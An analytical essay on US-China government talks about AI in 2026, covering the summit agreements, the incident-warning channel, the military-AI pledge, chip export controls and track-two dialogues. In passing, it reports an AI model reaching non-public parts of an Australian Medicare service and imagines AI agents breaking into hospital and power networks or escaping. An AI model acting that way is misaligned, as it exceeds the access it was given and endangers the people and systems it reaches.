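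The two sides first discussed AI during trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on AI during economic consultations in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, concentrated on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

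Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the results late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. The two countries planned to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and to set up the channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed these plans alongside tariff cuts, Iran's nuclear programme and two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

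CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in these results, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. On the scale, the Washington summit counts as talk, with a promise to exchange information later.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Xi, by contrast, told Trump that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

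A reporter then asked China's foreign ministry whether a two-country dialogue was closer to the American model of governance than to China's own. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel but was also willing to keep talking to the United States directly. The two governments could therefore hold talks while keeping their opposing views of who should govern AI.

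### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what he expected from the next summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, which would count as an exchange of information. He also said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

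Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. It is unclear who chose that phrase or which guardrails it covers. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence but had not discussed how to define it.

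The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he described the promise in two other ways in the same interview, saying next that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

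These promises differ a great deal in practice. If a general ordered an attack by a hundred drones that pick their own targets, it would comply with the last version because a human launched it, but break the first because AI decided whom to strike. The looser version fits American policy better, since the Pentagon had spent the year punishing Anthropic for refusing to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons.

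Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Checking compliance would be very hard, because the same drone can either wait for a human's approval or act without it, depending on its software.

### Two governments' versions of the same agreements

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the two September announcements side by side. They match closely, unlike the two accounts of Shenzhen:

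| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, in Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | No specific promise |

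"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about machines smarter than the best human minds. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Chinese statements kept the ordinary one. The difference could matter if an official had to decide whether an incident was serious enough to report. An ordinary AI agent can break into a hospital's network, and it would be wrong to delay a warning while the two governments argued about whether the agent was superintelligent.

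The gap over military AI is more important. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That passage does not mention weapons or military decisions, so Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's claim but could also refer to civilian uses such as chatbots and power stations. In Lima, both governments had published the same commitment about nuclear weapons. Shenzhen therefore counts as stated restraint only on the American account, and the Lima commitment, though narrower, is firmer.

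Placed on the scale, the meetings look like this:

| Meeting | Level reached |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talk |
| Lima, November 2024 | Stated restraint on nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talk |
| Washington, September 2026 | Talk, with an exchange of information promised |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Stated restraint on the American account, talk on the Chinese one |

Nothing in two and a half years reached verified restraint.

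### Whether the November exchange took place

Public accounts don't make clear whether officials held the exchange planned for November. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported that on 8 October a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to another department. By 17 November the governments had announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's account of Shenzhen doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month.

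Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Either way, neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's account mentions a shared test method, the most useful result Bessent had predicted.

Trade talks moved faster and more openly. China's commerce ministry announced that a new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would follow (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

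### Who would send a warning, and when

The incident channel was in a similar state. EconoTimes found in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after receiving one. By comparison, the American and Soviet memorandum of June 1963 that set up the Cold War hotline specified the cable route, a backup radio link and which side would supply the machines, and the line opened ten weeks later. The same interval after the Washington summit ended on 4 December 2026. Secret arrangements for the AI channel may exist, but a company whose model had escaped would not know from the public announcements whether its government had to tell Beijing.

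EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that a technical accident could look like an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity firm's network, Chinese officials might conclude that American intelligence sent it, and retaliate. A quick message explaining the accident could prevent that, but only if they believed it. They might not, because an American spy agency would also want its real attacks to look like accidents. Regularly using the channel for small incidents would help, because each side could learn how reliable the other's warnings had been.

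A government also can't pass on a warning it never received. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Australia is a close American ally, but *Information Age* reported in November that its government did not learn of the breach until September. An alert channel would need rules requiring companies to report incidents to their own governments quickly, and the September announcements contain none.

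Some Chinese participants seem to have thought about these details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, asked people involved in the talks what the November exchange could achieve. Someone close to the Chinese negotiating team explained that time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to work on specific issues in November. The account suggested three:

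- a shared way of grading risks, including a definition of serious loss of control;
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and with what consequences for failing to report;
- a place for AI in broader exchanges between the two countries, with more countries having a say.

These were suggestions in a state-linked outlet, and China's official summary did not list them. Bessent's agenda also covers incidents but emphasizes testing before release more. Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who doubts that deregulation brings security, argued in the Caixin article that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the dialogue close to regulation, which Trump has resisted. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation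 could hamper innovation.

### Chip controls before and during the talks

Advanced chips are the main source of American leverage over Chinese AI, and the United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on selling them to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. In July it allowed the sales again, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, with the government receiving 25%. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure in the export rules.

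On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department changed direction again and tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. The new curbs may partly reflect domestic politics, since they followed allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia's leadership. Beijing called the allegations groundless.

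Another sign of rivalry came the same week, when a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries would affect the summit. She objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI but said the two sides were still in touch about the meeting, according to Zeng (2026) in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

Chip policy and AI talks have moved largely independently. Washington relaxed its chip controls in the second half of 2025, when there were no official AI talks, and tightened them in November 2026, just before a summit that discussed AI safety. China went ahead with that summit anyway. If hostile acts ruled out cooperation, as is commonly argued, the curbs should at least have led Beijing to drop AI from the agenda.

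### Trading chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would relax its export controls on chips and China would accept safety commitments in return, such as testing its models for dangerous abilities or limiting its largest training runs. The exchange looks natural because China wants fewer restrictions on chips and many Americans want assurances about Chinese AI. Supporters can point out that the United States will have to offer something valuable to get a promise that is hard for China to make, and that Chinese officials raised the restrictions themselves in Geneva.

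American analysts who reject the bargain mainly object that chips are hard to take back. A government could break its safety promise overnight and still have a working data centre. To illustrate this commitment problem with invented numbers, suppose the chips are worth 10 to China and keeping the promise reduces its gain by 4. If all the chips arrive at once, China gets 10 by breaking the promise afterwards and only 6 by keeping it.

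Delivering the chips gradually would help keep China to its promise. Suppose China receives chips worth 1 each year and loses 0.4 a year by keeping the promise. If it breaks the promise, it avoids the 0.4 loss once but gives up a net gain of 0.6 in every later year, so it does better to keep its word. But this works only if the United States notices the breach before the next delivery, and the methods for checking how a country uses its chips are not yet ready.

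The bargain could also weaken the safety it is meant to improve. More chips would help China build more capable models, some of them for its army, and would shrink the lead that might give American developers time to test. Bessent made a version of this argument after Shenzhen, calling America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Opponents add that China already has its own reasons to prevent AI accidents. If the United States offers concessions in return for Chinese caution, China may withhold that caution until it is offered more. This objection is convincing for a warning channel, which benefits both countries and requires little from either, but weaker for a limit on training, which would require China to give up something it values.

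Rented computing power might suit such a bargain better than chips sold outright. An American company that rents out chips in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer on the day a promise is broken, and can see at least roughly how much computing the customer uses. The November curbs restricted this kind of access, so they ruled out the version of the deal that would have been easiest to reverse.

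Weak Chinese demand for the H200 is a further problem. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to build their own supply of chips. If Beijing would rather depend on Huawei than buy the chips it can already get, offering more H200s will do little to secure safety commitments. Nvidia's best chips would be more tempting to Beijing but more dangerous for Washington to offer. So far the United States has relaxed its controls in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue, and neither the 15% deal nor the 25% one included a Chinese safety commitment.

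### What informal dialogues contributed

Experts from both countries kept meeting while their officials were not talking. Diplomats call these meetings "track two" because the participants don't speak for their governments, although some advise officials or used to be officials.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2024 it produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful because the two governments don't agree on what to call the technology. AI companies took part in other meetings, including one in Geneva in 2023, where staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts months before the official delegations went there.

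The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for international arrangements for emergencies, including incident reporting. Two years later, the American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel.

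The order of events doesn't prove that the scientists gave officials the idea. Governments have known about hotlines since 1963, and a series of AI accidents in 2026 could have led anyone to propose one. The clearest sign that informal talks reached the official process is modest. Yuyuan Tantian consulted a core participant in track-two talks, a former OpenAI engineer, and the California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could build trust with China before Washington did. Yuyuan Tantian concluded that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier.

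Experts meeting informally can also work out details that summits leave open, such as a reporting form, though only governments can appoint the people who will answer the alerts. In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion of practical next steps. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, thinks the governments could begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even that.

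### Three explanations for the talks

The record supports the claim that rivalry has so far blocked any step that required either government to give something up or that the other side could check. A broader claim, that rivalry blocks everything beyond talk, accounts for the wasted meeting in Geneva, the long freeze and the vagueness of the incident channel. It also fits Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and the absence of verified restraint. But it doesn't fit the Lima promise, which went beyond talk, or the resumption of the dialogue in 2026, when each government still treated the other as its main competitor.

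Another explanation is that rivalry and fear of losing control of AI together produced the talks. The leaders agreed to them in May 2026, soon after Anthropic built Mythos and Washington became alarmed about what such a model could do to computer networks. The September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter AI regulation, and by November *Qiushi* was warning about an intelligence explosion. This explanation also accounts for the choice of a warning channel. Rivalry made the channel harder to agree on but also more valuable, because rivals are more likely than friendly countries to mistake each other's accidents for attacks.

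If the two sides were motivated only by fear of losing control, though, they would probably have defined an incident quickly and put technical experts in charge. The presence of Bessent, who runs the Treasury, suggests a third explanation, that the talks mainly serve trade diplomacy. The AI exchanges in September took place during trade consultations. Both leaders needed achievements to announce, and Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections when he flew to Shenzhen. An AI dialogue is easy to announce and makes a tense relationship look productive.

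Trade diplomacy explains who negotiated and when, but not why they chose to discuss AI. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, pointed out that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Leaders who only wanted a success to announce could have settled for agreements on soybeans and pandas. Bessent also pressed for an alert system before the September summit, although a vaguer commitment would have been enough to announce. Shared fear better explains why AI got onto the agenda, while the trade talks gave officials a place to discuss it.

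Events in the next few months could help distinguish between these explanations. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. The trade explanation would look much weaker if the truce collapsed and officials still met to define an AI incident, and much stronger if the dialogue ended along with the tariff cuts.

A smaller sign would be a test of the incident channel. Operators on the Cold War hotline sent each other a test message every hour, often a passage from a novel or an encyclopaedia, to check that the line worked and the operator at the other end was alert.
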